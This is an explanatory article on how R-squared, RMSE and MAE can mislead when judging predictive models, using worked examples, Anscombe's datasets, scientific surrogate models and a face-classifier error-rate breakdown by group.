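# Can R-squared and RMSE Mislead? Judging a Model Across Regions and Scenarios

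## What do R-squared, RMSE and a test set measure?

R-squared and root mean square error (RMSE) summarize how closely a model's numerical predictions match the data. RMSE gives the typical size of the model's errors, in the units of the predicted quantity. R-squared, also known as the coefficient of determination, compares those errors with the errors from predicting the average every time. Researchers in fields such as hydrology, genetics and fusion research report one or both, and often cite a single value as the only evidence that a model works.

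Here, a model is any rule that turns inputs into a prediction. For example, a model might use the morning's air pressure, humidity and cloud cover to predict the afternoon's highest temperature. The three readings are the inputs, and the temperature is the target. The residual for each day is the observed temperature minus the predicted temperature, so it is positive if the prediction was too low and negative if it was too high.

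### Four measures on five days

Suppose the model made these predictions, in degrees Celsius:

| Day | Observed | Predicted | Residual | Absolute residual | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 22 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | 75 | 75 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The residuals sum to zero even though the model missed on three days out of five, because the misses cancel. So the usual measures get rid of the sign first, either by squaring or by taking absolute values. Write yᵢ for the observed value in case i, ŷᵢ for the predicted value, ȳ for the mean of the observed values and n for the number of cases. Then:

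- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = 6/5 = 1.2
- Root mean square error: RMSE = √MSE = 1.10 °C
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ|yᵢ − ŷᵢ| = 4/5 = 0.8 °C
- R-squared: R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = 1 − 6/68 = 0.91

The 68 is the sum of the squared differences between each day's observed temperature and the mean, 15 °C. Those differences are −5, −3, 0, 3 and 5.

MSE is measured in squared degrees, which are hard to interpret. Its square root, RMSE, is in degrees, as is MAE, but RMSE gives large errors more weight. Day 5 supplies half of the total absolute error and two thirds of the squared error. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the debate over which to prefer back about two centuries and concludes that neither is inherently better. If the errors follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the model with the lowest MSE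 is also the one under which the observed data are most likely, because the predictions enter the logarithm of the normal likelihood only through the sum of squared residuals. If they follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it is the model with the lowest MAE. When a paper reports both RMSE and MAE, readers can roughly check whether the errors look normal. Normal errors centred on zero make RMSE about 1.25 times MAE, and a much higher ratio usually means that a few cases supply most of the squared error.

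R-squared compares a model's squared error with the variance of the target. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) point out in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE* that an MSE of 0.7 could belong to an excellent model or a poor one, depending on how much the target varies. Dividing by that variation removes the units, so a study that uses a depression scale from 0 to 100 becomes comparable with one that uses a scale from 0 to 10. For this reason, Chicco and colleagues recommend R-squared as the standard measure in every scientific field. Their recommendation assumes that the target's spread is a fair basis for comparison, which isn't always true.

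On one fixed set of cases, the choice between R-squared and RMSE makes no difference to which model wins. The denominator is the same for every model, so R-squared, MSE and RMSE put them in the same order. Anyone who knows s, the standard deviation of the observed values, can also convert one into the other:

RMSE = s × √(1 − R²)

Here s is 3.69 °C, and 3.69 × √(6/68) gives back the 1.10.

### Three definitions of R-squared

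The formula above is only one of those in circulation. The statistician Tarald Kvålseth sorted eight of them in 1985, as kvr2's *Pitfalls of R2*, a guide to a statistics package built to compare them, recounts. Three are common:

1. One minus the error ratio, as above.
2. The squared correlation between observed and predicted values. Correlation measures how closely the pairs lie to some straight line, whatever its slope and height.
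3. The share of variance explained, meaning the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the observed values.

Textbooks can treat these as one quantity because they are equal in the standard textbook case, ordinary least squares regression with an intercept (a constant term). This method chooses the coefficients of a linear formula to minimize the sum of squared residuals. With an intercept, the residuals on the training data average zero and are uncorrelated with the fitted values. The variation in the target then equals the variation of the fitted values plus the variation of the residuals, so definitions 1 and 3 give the same result. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, proves that the squared correlation also equals this number.

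Outside that case, the three definitions can disagree. The temperature predictions did not come from a least-squares fit to those five days, and the definitions give 0.91, 0.97 and 1.53. The last would mean that the model explains 153 per cent of the variance, which is impossible. It exceeds 1 because the predictions vary more than the temperatures did. Correcting the predictions with a least-squares line through the five pairs (3.03 plus 0.798 times the prediction) would reduce that variation, and all three definitions would then give 0.97. The squared correlation is therefore the score that the model would get after the best straight-line correction, which nobody has applied to its actual output.

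The definitions of R-squared give more widely different results in an example from *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, the manual page for the R-squared function in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The observed values are 1, 2, 3 and the predictions are 3, 2, 1. The squared correlation is a perfect 1 because the points lie exactly on a line, even though the line slopes the wrong way. The share of variance is also 1. The error-ratio formula gives −3, while predicting 2 every time would have given 0.

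The negative value is valid, despite the name "R-squared". For least squares with an intercept, scored on its own training data, R-squared runs from 0 to 1, because the fit can do no worse than predicting the mean. On new data it has no lower limit, and Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, give the range as minus infinity to 1. A value below zero means that predicting the mean would have been better. *Geometry-Aware Smoothing Selection for Noisy Scattered Surface Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of methods for rebuilding surfaces from scattered measurements, counts any test with a negative R-squared as a predictive failure. From here on, this report uses the first definition of R-squared.

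The first definition doesn't specify which mean to use in the denominator. The scikit-learn function uses the mean of the cases it is scoring, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. Hawinkel and colleagues instead compare the model with a baseline that predicts the mean of the training data. They multiply the baseline's expected squared error by (n + 1)/n to account for the error in estimating that mean from n cases. With 100 training cases, this correction is only 1 per cent. The choice of mean matters more when the new cases have a different average from the training cases.

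### Why the score comes from unseen cases

A model can get a perfect score by memorizing its data. Suppose the temperature model stores every morning in its records with the temperature that followed, and looks up the answer. On those days its RMSE is 0 and its R-squared is 1, but on a new morning it has nothing to look up. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide uses this kind of model to explain overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the training data along with, or instead of, the pattern that carries over to new cases.

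The milder form is harder to spot. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) gives a formula for the expected R-squared of a least-squares regression when the analyst leaves out one case, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing case and repeats this for every case. With 100 cases, none far from the others, and ten inputs that truly account for 10 per cent of the target's variance, the regression will have an average R-squared of about 0.19 on its own training data, because the coefficients also fit noise. On the left-out cases, the formula gives about −0.02. The relationship is real, but the fitted model does slightly worse than predicting the mean, because errors in the eleven estimated coefficients reduce accuracy more than such a weak relationship improves it. The inputs would have to account for about 12 per cent of the variance for the model to match the mean.

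Modellers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's adjustable numbers, and the validation set to choose the method, the settings and when to stop training. They then score the final model on the test set, which they have not used for either step. The European Union's AI Act divides data in much the same way. Under the definitions in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, validation data is for tuning the system and testing data is for evaluating it independently.

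Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises researchers to set the test data aside at the start and use them only once, on a single final model. If someone tries fifty models on the test set and reports the best, they have picked that model partly because it happened to suit those particular cases, and they have in effect used the test set as training data.

One example comes from MAST Upgrade, a fusion experiment in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma. A program called EDGE2D-EIRENE simulates the edge of that plasma, and in one set of runs it took a median of 2.61 hours per run. In *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade*, Holt, Zanisi and colleagues (2026) used 23,379 finished runs to train and test neural networks that predict twelve of the program's outputs, at about two milliseconds per prediction. They drew 4,676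 runs at random as a test set. About 3,700 of the rest formed a validation set, which they used to decide when to slow training and when to stop it. They fitted the networks to the remaining 15,000 or so. They also calculated the constants for rescaling the inputs without using the test set.

A score from such a test set estimates an average. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes such error measures as approximations to an integral over the input space, the set of all combinations of input values that a model may receive. With a finite test set, the integral becomes a sum, and each part of the input space counts in proportion to the number of test cases it contains. The way the modeller split the data therefore determines how much each part of the input space contributes to the average.

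### Reading a score of 0.98

The networks of Holt and colleagues are surrogates, fast models trained to imitate a slow simulation or a costly experiment. One of them predicts the density of nitrogen at the boundary of the plasma's core, with an R-squared of 0.983 on the test set. Holt and colleagues also fitted a baseline, which is a simple or existing method that a model has to beat to be worth using. Their baseline was a linear regression on the same six inputs, and its R-squared was 0.46.

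By the conversion formula, an R-squared of 0.983 means that the network's RMSE is about 13 per cent of the standard deviation of the target, compared with 73 per cent for the baseline. A user who runs the network on new cases from the same ranges of inputs can expect errors of about 13 per cent of that standard deviation, on average. This is a strong result, especially since the baseline shows that a straight-line formula does poorly on the same task.

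But the RMSE for this output is 3.6 times the MAE, far above the ratio of 1.25 expected for normally distributed errors. A minority of runs therefore probably accounts for most of the squared error, and the score doesn't show where those runs are. They may cluster in one region, a part of the input space that a user can define before seeing the outcome, such as all runs with a high rate of nitrogen injection. For a different output, Holt and colleagues examined a narrow subset of the test runs. R-squared was 0.989 overall but −8.02 in that subset, largely because the true values there hardly vary.

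The random split also limits the claim because, as Holt and colleagues state, it tests interpolation among conditions like those in the training data. A plasma shape not represented in that data would be out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or different conditions, and the 0.983 doesn't show how well the networks would handle it. The score also doesn't measure agreement with the physical experiment, because the "observed" values in the test set are outputs of the simulation. Measurements from the machine would be another scenario, meaning a distinct condition of use with its own test data.

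Most readers of a modelling paper see only one sentence about the model's accuracy, such as "R-squared 0.98 on the test set", and they may want to use the model in a way the modeller never considered. How much can they infer from that sentence about the errors they will meet in their own region and scenario?

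## Can R-squared be high for a bad model and low for a good one?

An R-squared of 0.98 doesn't tell a reader how large a model's errors are, because it measures them against the spread of the target. Turned round, the conversion formula between R-squared and RMSE reads:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / s)²

where s is the standard deviation of the observed values. R-squared therefore goes up when the predictions get better, but also when the test cases differ more from one another.

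### Same error, different spread

Suppose a model predicts afternoon temperatures with an RMSE of 2 °C in two places. At an inland station, where temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 °C, R-squared is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. On an island with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, it is 1 − 4/6.25 = 0.36. A gardener who can tolerate errors of 2 °C would find the model equally accurate in both places. Still, the lower R-squared reflects how little the model improves on always predicting the island's average, which would give an RMSE of 2.5 °C.

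The best-known attack on R-squared starts from this dependence. It comes from lecture notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote for a course at Carnegie Mellon University (2015). If a target follows a straight line in one input, plus random noise, then in a large sample:

R² = β² Var(X) / (β² Var(X) + σ²)

Here β is the slope of the line, Var(X) is the variance of the input and σ² is the variance of the noise. A narrow range of inputs or a lot of noise pushes R-squared towards 0, even if the model has exactly the right form.

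For one simulation in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, Clay Ford generated 100 points from y = 2 + 1.2x, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 and fitted a straight line. R-squared was 0.94 when x ran from 1 to 10 but only 0.15 when x ran from 1 to 2 with the same noise, although the mean squared error was 0.647 both times.

In another simulation, Ford kept x between 1 and 10 and raised the standard deviation of the noise in steps from 0.5 to 20. R-squared fell towards 0, from roughly 0.98 to 0.02 by Shalizi's formula. The low score accurately reflects the worse predictions, but it's no reason to look for a better model, because the straight line is already correct and the remaining error is just noise.

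Researchers can sometimes calculate such a limit in advance. A tissue sample's reading for a gene combines contributions from many cell types. In *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk*, Naveh, Miller and Keinan (2026) calculate how well a linear method could recover the gene's activity in one cell type from that reading alone. With 20 cell types in equal amounts, all equally variable and independent of each other, the highest possible R-squared is 0.05. Their own neural network, which uses many genes at once, had a median R-squared of 0.19 across 106 pairs of gene and cell type. In data on 998 lung cancer patients, pairs with a low R-squared were about as informative about survival as pairs with a high one, although the survival predictions were only modestly better than chance.

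### Two groups, one score

The spread of the target can also come from differences that the user already knows about. Suppose half the cases belong to a group with a mean of 0 and half to a group with a mean of 100, and the standard deviation within each group is 5. A model that knows only which group a case belongs to, and predicts the group's mean, has a mean squared error of 25. The variance of the whole set is 25 plus 50², or 2,525, because each group's mean lies 50 away from the overall mean. So:

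- Overall: R² = 1 − 25/2,525 = 0.990
- Inside either group: R² = 1 − 25/25 = 0

A much worse model, with an RMSE of 10 in both groups, would still have an R-squared of 0.96 overall, but −3 within each group. The overall R-squared is a reasonable guide for telling the groups apart, but useless for telling cases apart within a group.

Economists can get a high R-squared from a bad model when they predict people's consumption from mobile phone records and then use the predictions to measure whether a cash transfer helped. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, points out that a model could predict well by learning who lives in a wealthy area. A transfer doesn't change where people live, so the model would predict no effect even if consumption rose. In the real dataset that Reich used to set up the simulations, fixed differences between people accounted for 92 per cent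 of the variance. A model that captured those differences perfectly, and nothing else, would have an R-squared of 0.92 and predict no change for anybody. To check for this problem, Reich proposes collecting outcomes from the same people at two times and regressing the predicted changes on the observed changes. A slope near 0 means that the model has learned only the fixed differences between people.

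Biologists have found the same pattern in gene activity. In *AUC-PR is a More Informative Metric for Assessing the Biological Relevance*, a model given only the cell type reaches an R-squared of 0.87 across all genes in one kind of stimulated immune cell. It does much worse on the genes whose activity the stimulation changes, the ones an experimenter would want to find. The review *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* describes a similar weakness in models that predict gene activity from DNA. Their predictions correlate fairly well with measurements across one person's genes, but far less well across people for the same gene.

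The groups don't have to be as far apart as 0 and 100. Hydrologists use the R-squared formula under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a river-flow model that scores 0.77 on one period, 0.75 on the next, which contains a flood, and 0.80 on both together. The combined score can be higher than both because R-squared isn't an average of its parts. Joining the periods replaces their separate means with a shared one that differs from each, which enlarges the denominator. Klotz and colleagues prove that the overall score can't fall below the lowest score of any part, while its only upper limit is 1.

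They also describe a simple repair, which is to divide every part's mean squared error by the variance of one fixed reference period, such as the training data. The overall score then lies between the scores of the parts. In the two-group example, using the whole dataset as the reference would give 0.990 both overall and in each group. The scores would be consistent, but a reader could no longer tell from them that the model can't distinguish between cases in the same group.

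### A good score for the wrong shape

R-squared compares a model with a flat line at the mean, and on a steep curve almost any tilted line fits better than a flat one. Ford drew 50 values of x from a distribution with a mean of 200 and a long upper tail, then set y to (x − 1)² times a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. A straight line through these points had an R-squared of 0.85, although the points clearly curve when plotted.

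Suppose y is exactly x², with no noise, and x is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The best straight line is 10x − 16.7, which has an R-squared of 0.94. At x = 0, it predicts −16.7 when the true value is 0. At x = 20, outside the fitted range, it predicts 183, less than half the true value of 400.

The statistician Francis Anscombe published the classic demonstration in 1973. It consists of four datasets of eleven points each. In all four, to two significant figures or better, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.5, the least-squares line is y = 3 + 0.5x, R-squared is 0.67 and RMSE is 1.1. Only a plot shows how different they are:

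| Dataset | What the plot shows | How well the line serves |
|---|---|---|
| I | Points scattered around a straight line | It is a fair summary |
| II | A smooth curve that rises, flattens and starts to fall | It misses the bend; at x = 20 it predicts 13, where the curve has dropped to about −1 |
| III | Ten points almost exactly on a shallower line, and one far above it | The stray point tilts the line and supplies about three quarters of the squared error |
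| IV | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 | The lone point determines the slope by itself |

RMSE is the same in all four of Anscombe's datasets, so switching from R-squared to mean squared error, as Shalizi advises, would not reveal the curve or the outliers. Unidata, a data centre for earth scientists, cites these datasets and advises its readers to plot their data whatever measure they use.

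### Squared correlation and molecular properties

Bad predictions can also get a high score when someone reports the squared correlation as R-squared. If every prediction equals twice the true value plus ten, the squared correlation is exactly 1. For the five days in the temperature example, with observed values from 10 to 20 °C, those predictions would be 30, 34, 40, 46 and 50 °C. RMSE would be 25 °C, and R-squared would be about −46.

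This confusion was common among chemists who predict the properties of molecules, such as solubility or toxicity, from their structure. They often plot the observed values in the test set against the predicted ones, fit a line and report how well it fits. In *Beware of R2*, Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015) object that the line is a second model, fitted to the data meant to test the first. They examined a popular set of criteria, which Tropsha had helped create, that required a squared correlation above 0.6 and a line through the origin that fit about as well, with a slope near 1.

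Alexander and colleagues built two test sets that meet these criteria even though the predictions are poor. In one, the squared correlation is 0.60 but R-squared is only 0.22. In the other, the points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.85, so the squared correlation is 1, but R-squared is −1.28 and RMSE is 1.3, although the observed values span only 2.5.

They also warn that for a line forced through the origin, R and some versions of Excel switch without notice to a formula that compares the model with predicting 0 instead of the mean. The two formulas can give very different scores if the target is far from 0. Always predicting 15 °C on the five temperature days would score 0.94 under the formula that compares with 0, when it should score 0.

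The squared correlation can still be worth reporting. For example, Alexander and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the melting points of ionic liquids, which are salts with low melting points, and tested it on 154 compounds. R-squared was only 0.17, but the squared correlation was 0.47. The predictions were too low for compounds that melt at low temperatures and too high for those that melt at high ones, but they ranked the compounds in roughly the right order. That may be enough for a chemist who only wants to know which compounds to make first.

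For numerical prediction, Alexander and colleagues recommend a test-set R-squared above 0.6, calculated with the error-ratio formula, and an RMSE below 10 per cent of the target's range. They regard RMSE as the better guide to usefulness. In one of their examples, extending the range of the data raised R-squared from 0.49 to 0.79 but left RMSE unchanged. A wider range also makes their 10 per cent rule easier to pass, so it has the same weakness as R-squared. The 10 per cent rule is often stricter than the R-squared threshold. If the target is spread evenly over its range, an RMSE of 10 per cent of that range corresponds to an R-squared of 0.88. Alexander and colleagues add that the acceptable error depends on the intended use, and a chemist who knows how much error is acceptable does not need the 10 per cent rule.

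### Outliers and small samples

Economists usually report R-squared for the same data they used to fit the model. *How much should we trust R2 and adjusted R2* (2023) measures how much this inflates R-squared, by repeating 279 regressions from 100 papers in four leading economics journals. It compares the published kind of R-squared with a leave-one-out version, which predicts each case from a model fitted to all the others. At the median, ordinary R-squared was 40 per cent higher than the leave-one-out version. Adjusted R-squared, which penalises the number of inputs, was still 21 per cent higher.

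The excess error on left-out cases was larger in regressions with more inputs or with outliers, and smaller in larger samples. Outliers here are cases with unusual inputs that pull the fitted line towards themselves, like the lone point in Anscombe's fourth dataset. One regression on 58 regions of the Soviet Union had an R-squared of 0.58 and a leave-one-out R-squared of 0.00001. In a simulation with 100 cases and a true R-squared of 0.81, adding 50 inputs of pure noise raised ordinary R-squared above 0.9 and lowered the leave-one-out value below 0.65.

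The study defines its leave-one-out score as a squared correlation, which is awkward because a bad model can score high. Suppose a model has no inputs and predicts each left-out case from the mean of the rest. On the five temperature days, it predicts 16.25 °C for the coldest day and 13.75 °C for the hottest, because leaving out a low value raises the mean. The correlation between predictions and temperatures is −1, so the squared correlation is a perfect 1. The error-ratio formula gives an R-squared of −0.56. Since the squared correlation is never lower than R-squared, the study's figure of 40 per cent is, if anything, too small.

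Tipton shows how far the two can diverge in real data, using smartphone records to predict how sociable 620 people are. With all 1,821 phone measures, least squares fits the training data perfectly but predicts new cases far worse than the mean does. With 100 of the measures, the leave-one-out predictions have a correlation of 0.24 with sociability but an R-squared of −0.17. They rank people sensibly but are spread far too widely. Ridge regression, a variant of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards 0, has an R-squared of 0.08 with the same 100 measures.

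Tipton estimates that those measures account for between 7 and 20 per cent of the variance in the population. The negative score therefore comes from the method and the sample size, not from the lack of a relationship. The score was low partly because most of the measures were heavily skewed, with extreme values for a few people. Replacing the values with rank-based ones raised the least-squares score to 0.004. An out-of-sample R-squared thus describes a particular model trained on a particular amount of data, and more data could raise it even if the underlying relationship stayed the same. It also varies by chance with the cases in the sample. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error for it, which lets researchers add a confidence interval and test whether a model predicts better than the mean.

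### How much does the defence answer?

Shalizi writes of R-squared, "I have never found a situation where it helped at all." Chicco and colleagues defend it mainly by arguing that, unlike RMSE, it has a fixed reference point, the error of predicting the mean.

They support this with five invented cases and two medical datasets. Most of that evidence bears on a different rival, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), which divides each error by the average size of the observed and predicted values. In one case, the true values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the model gets all of them right except for ten, where it predicts 0. SMAPE, rescaled so that 1 is best, gives the same result wherever the ten errors fall:

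| Values predicted as 0 | Rescaled SMAPE | R-squared | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 2.0 |
| 51 to 60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 17.6 |
| 91 to 100 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 30.2 |

R-squared and RMSE both penalize missing a value of 100 by 100 more than missing a value of 1 by 1. The case shows that SMAPE is a poor measure here, but not whether R-squared or RMSE is better.

The medical results have the same limitation. Chicco and colleagues compared three methods of predicting a numerical code for the diagnosis, using records from 615 people, some with hepatitis. R-squared, MSE and RMSE all ranked random forests first, linear regression second and a decision tree third, while SMAPE and the other percentage measure ranked the decision tree first. Chicco and colleagues treat the agreement among three of the six measures as a sign that R-squared is the most informative. But as they acknowledge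 elsewhere in the paper, those three always rank methods in the same order on a given dataset, so their agreement adds no evidence.

Another of their cases supports the critics. Twenty points lie close to the line y = x, and the model is that line, so it is correct throughout. Its R-squared is −16 on the first two points, 0.72 on the first four and 0.96 on all twenty. The main change is in the range of the data. This conflicts with their statement that an R-squared of 0.8 clearly indicates very good performance whatever the distribution of the true values. They also concede that R-squared can be good overall but low in several local subsets, as in the two-group example.

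Using the mean as the reference point is also less neutral than it looks. In a fourth case, the true values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the model always predicts 1. The model is exactly right five times out of seven, and its mean absolute error is 0.43, compared with 0.61 for predicting the mean. Its R-squared is nevertheless −0.35, which Chicco and colleagues take as proof that something is badly wrong. The model is worse than the mean only if large errors should get as much weight as squaring gives them.

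The objection to reporting RMSE by itself still holds. On an island where temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C, anyone could achieve a good-sounding RMSE of 2 °C by always predicting the average, but the R-squared would be zero. R-squared is also hard to replace in a study with many different targets. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) uses it partly because it puts yes-or-no outcomes, ordered categories and continuous quantities on one scale, where predicting the mean of the training data scores zero. In hydrology, *When Are Models Useful?* (Koutsoyiannis, 2025) still calls the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency the best measure of whether a model is appropriate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) is more cautious and recommends reading R-squared alongside MAE and RMSE, because R-squared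 doesn't directly express the size of the errors.

None of these reasons requires comparing the model with the overall mean. A modeller who knows that the cases come from two groups can instead divide the model's squared error by the squared error of predicting each group's own mean. The model that scored 0.990 would then score 0, and a model could score above 0 only by telling cases apart within a group.

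## How does an average error hide a failing region?

Comparing a model with each group's own mean changes only the denominator of R-squared. The numerator is still the model's squared error summed over all the test cases, so a region with few cases has little effect on it, even if the model does badly there.

### The weighted sum

Divide the n test cases into regions so that each case belongs to exactly one. Region r contains nᵣ cases, which is a share wᵣ = nᵣ/n of the test set. Adding up the squared residuals one region at a time gives the same total as adding them all at once, so:

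MSE = (1/n) Σᵣ (squared residuals in r) = Σᵣ (nᵣ/n) × (squared residuals in r)/nᵣ = Σᵣ wᵣ MSEᵣ

The overall mean squared error is the average of the regions' mean squared errors, weighted by each region's share of the test cases. This holds for any model and any pattern of errors.

Take a surrogate that predicts a machine's temperature at four load levels, from A, the lightest, to D, the heaviest. Most of the test cases are at light load:

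| Load level | Share of test cases | RMSE (°C) | MSE | Share × MSE | Part of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 14.5% |
| B | 20% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 10.6% |
| C | 8% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.180 | 15.0% |
| D | 2% | 6.0 | 36.00 | 0.720 | 59.9% |
| All | 100% | 1.10 | 1.203 | 1.203 | 100% |

The overall RMSE is √1.203, or 1.10 °C. If the temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 °C, R-squared is 1 − 1.203/100 = 0.988. Level D accounts for 60 per cent of the squared error, but neither score shows this, because a model with an RMSE of 1.10 °C at every level would get the same two scores. An engineer who runs the machine at level D will get an RMSE more than five times the overall figure, while one who runs it at level A will get less than half that figure.

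A reader who knows a region's share of the test cases, wᵣ, can calculate the largest RMSE the region could have. A region can't contribute more than the total squared error, so its RMSE is at most the overall RMSE divided by √wᵣ. For level D, that limit is 1.10/√0.02, or 7.8 °C. For a region with one test case in a thousand, it is 35 °C, and for a region with no test cases there is no limit.

The weights come from the test set, which may not match how people use the machine. If the machine spent equal time at each level, the same surrogate would have an RMSE of 3.1 °C.

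### Why MAE hides level D better than RMSE

The weighted sum also works for MAE, with absolute errors in place of squared ones. If the errors at each level are normal and centred on zero, each level's MAE is about 0.8 times its RMSE. The overall MAE is then 0.60 °C, and level D contributes only 16 per cent of it. MAE also gives a much looser upper bound on the error at level D than RMSE does. With an overall MAE of 0.60 °C, the MAE at level D could be as high as 0.60/0.02, or 30 °C.

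This matters when someone uses the score to choose between models. Suppose a new version of the surrogate cuts the RMSE at level A from 0.5 to 0.3 °C but does worse at level D. The new version has a lower overall RMSE only if its RMSE at level D stays below about 6.4 °C, but its overall MAE is lower until that figure reaches 13 °C.

Statisticians value median-based measures because outliers barely affect them, but for the same reason these measures hide level D almost completely. The median absolute error in this example is about 0.40 °C, and it would stay the same if every error at level D were a thousand degrees.

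Two models with the same RMSE can also have very different errors. Suppose that over 100 cases, one model misses by 1 °C every time, while another is exactly right 99 times and misses once by 10 °C. Both have an RMSE of 1 °C, but the MAE is 1 °C for the first and 0.1 °C for the second. A user who can tolerate errors of up to 2 °C could rely on the first model in all 100 cases, even though its MAE is ten times as large.

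### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Climate scientists have argued over this difference since Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error. They object that RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, but also on how unequal they are and on the square root of their number. In their example, sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2.0, but RMSE ranges from 2.0, when all four errors are 2, to 4.0, when three are zero and the fourth is 8. A later article in Eos, an earth-science magazine, adds that most models are more accurate than RMSE suggests.

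Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, gives the exact relation between the two:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

For the machine, this is 1.203 = 0.358 + 0.845. Willmott and Matsuura want to keep the second term out of the score. That term would be 0.23 without level D, so most of what they would leave out is evidence that level D is much worse than the other load levels.

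Chai and Draxler (2014) defended RMSE in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, partly because MAE may not adequately reflect some large errors. They also tested the complaint that RMSE grows with the number of errors, by drawing random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. RMSE varied between 0.65 and 1.48 with four errors, but stayed within 5 per cent of 1 with 100 or more, and didn't grow as they added more. The square root of the number of errors is only an upper limit on the ratio of RMSE to MAE, reached when all but one of the errors are zero.

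Their positive case for RMSE is weaker because it assumes model errors are usually normal. Chai's own earlier comparison of predicted nitrogen dioxide with satellite data had ratios of RMSE to MAE between 1.63 and 2.29, well above the 1.25 expected for normal errors. They also suggest it may be justifiable to throw out errors several orders of magnitude larger than the others. Errors at level D are only about twelve times those at level A, so the rule would not remove them, but a modeller who applied it more loosely would delete the failing region's errors.

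Hodson's rule, to use RMSE for normal errors and MAE for Laplace errors, doesn't settle the dispute here because the errors at the four load levels don't come from one distribution. Their spread is twelve times greater at D than at A, and Hodson notes that errors in river-flow models typically vary in spread too. The rule is also meant for picking the most likely model, not for finding out how a model performs at level D. For that, Hodson suggests extra measures of particular aspects of performance, such as the error at different levels of river flow.

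Reporting both measures would at least give a warning, because the ratio of RMSE to MAE for the machine is 1.83.

### Sparse training data in a laser-plasma surrogate

An average can hide a failing region much larger than level D, which has only 2 per cent of the test cases. *Surrogate Models studies for laser-plasma accelerator electron source design through numerical optimisation* (Kane, Drobniak and colleagues, 2024) trained three kinds of surrogate to imitate simulations of an electron source, in which a laser pulse passes through gas and accelerates electrons. The surrogates take four inputs, such as the gas pressure and the laser's focal position, and predict four properties of the electron beam. The 10,977 training runs came from random scans that covered some parts of the input space much more densely than others.

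The surrogates' R-squared was above 0.9 across 3,700 separate runs drawn evenly from the input ranges. To see where the surrogates did worse, Kane and colleagues rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and measured the density of training runs as the number per four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1. R-squared was significantly lower where this density was below 1. At least 30 per cent of the input space had too few training runs for them to be confident of an R-squared of 0.9.

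The weighted sum can hide large errors in a region of that size. Suppose the mean squared error is 2 per cent of the target's variance in the well-covered 70 per cent of test cases and 29 per cent of that variance, over fourteen times as high, in the other 30 per cent. The overall R-squared would still be about 0.9.

Kane and colleagues then swapped the two sets, training on the 3,700 evenly spread runs and testing on the 10,977. R-squared was between 0.95 and 0.98, depending on the type of surrogate, with about a third as much training data. The even coverage probably helped, but the swap also changed how much each region counted toward the score. Most cases in the new test set are where the original scans were dense, so R-squared is a weaker test of accuracy in the areas those scans covered sparsely.

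The new scores also hid an error in the beam's energy spread. The neural network had an R-squared of 0.97 for this spread, which ranged from under 0.1 to over 70 per cent in the data. The planned electron source needs a spread below 5 per cent. Kane and colleagues used the network to search for the best settings, then ran the simulation on 64 of them. The spread averaged 2.3 per cent in the network's predictions and 5 per cent in the simulation. The network's predictions of charge and energy for the same settings were nearly right. An error of 2.7 percentage points hardly affects R-squared when the target ranges over 70 points, but it can determine whether a design meets the 5 per cent limit.

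### Error rates for different faces

An error rate is also an average, of a score that is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer, so the weighted sum applies to classifiers too. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female. The tests, run in April and May 2017, used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The Face++ program was 90.0 per cent accurate overall, but it mislabelled 34.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men.

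IBM's program had a similar weakness, and its published figures show the weighted sum at work:

| Group | Share of portraits | IBM's error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% | 7.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| All | 100% | 12.1% | 12.1% |

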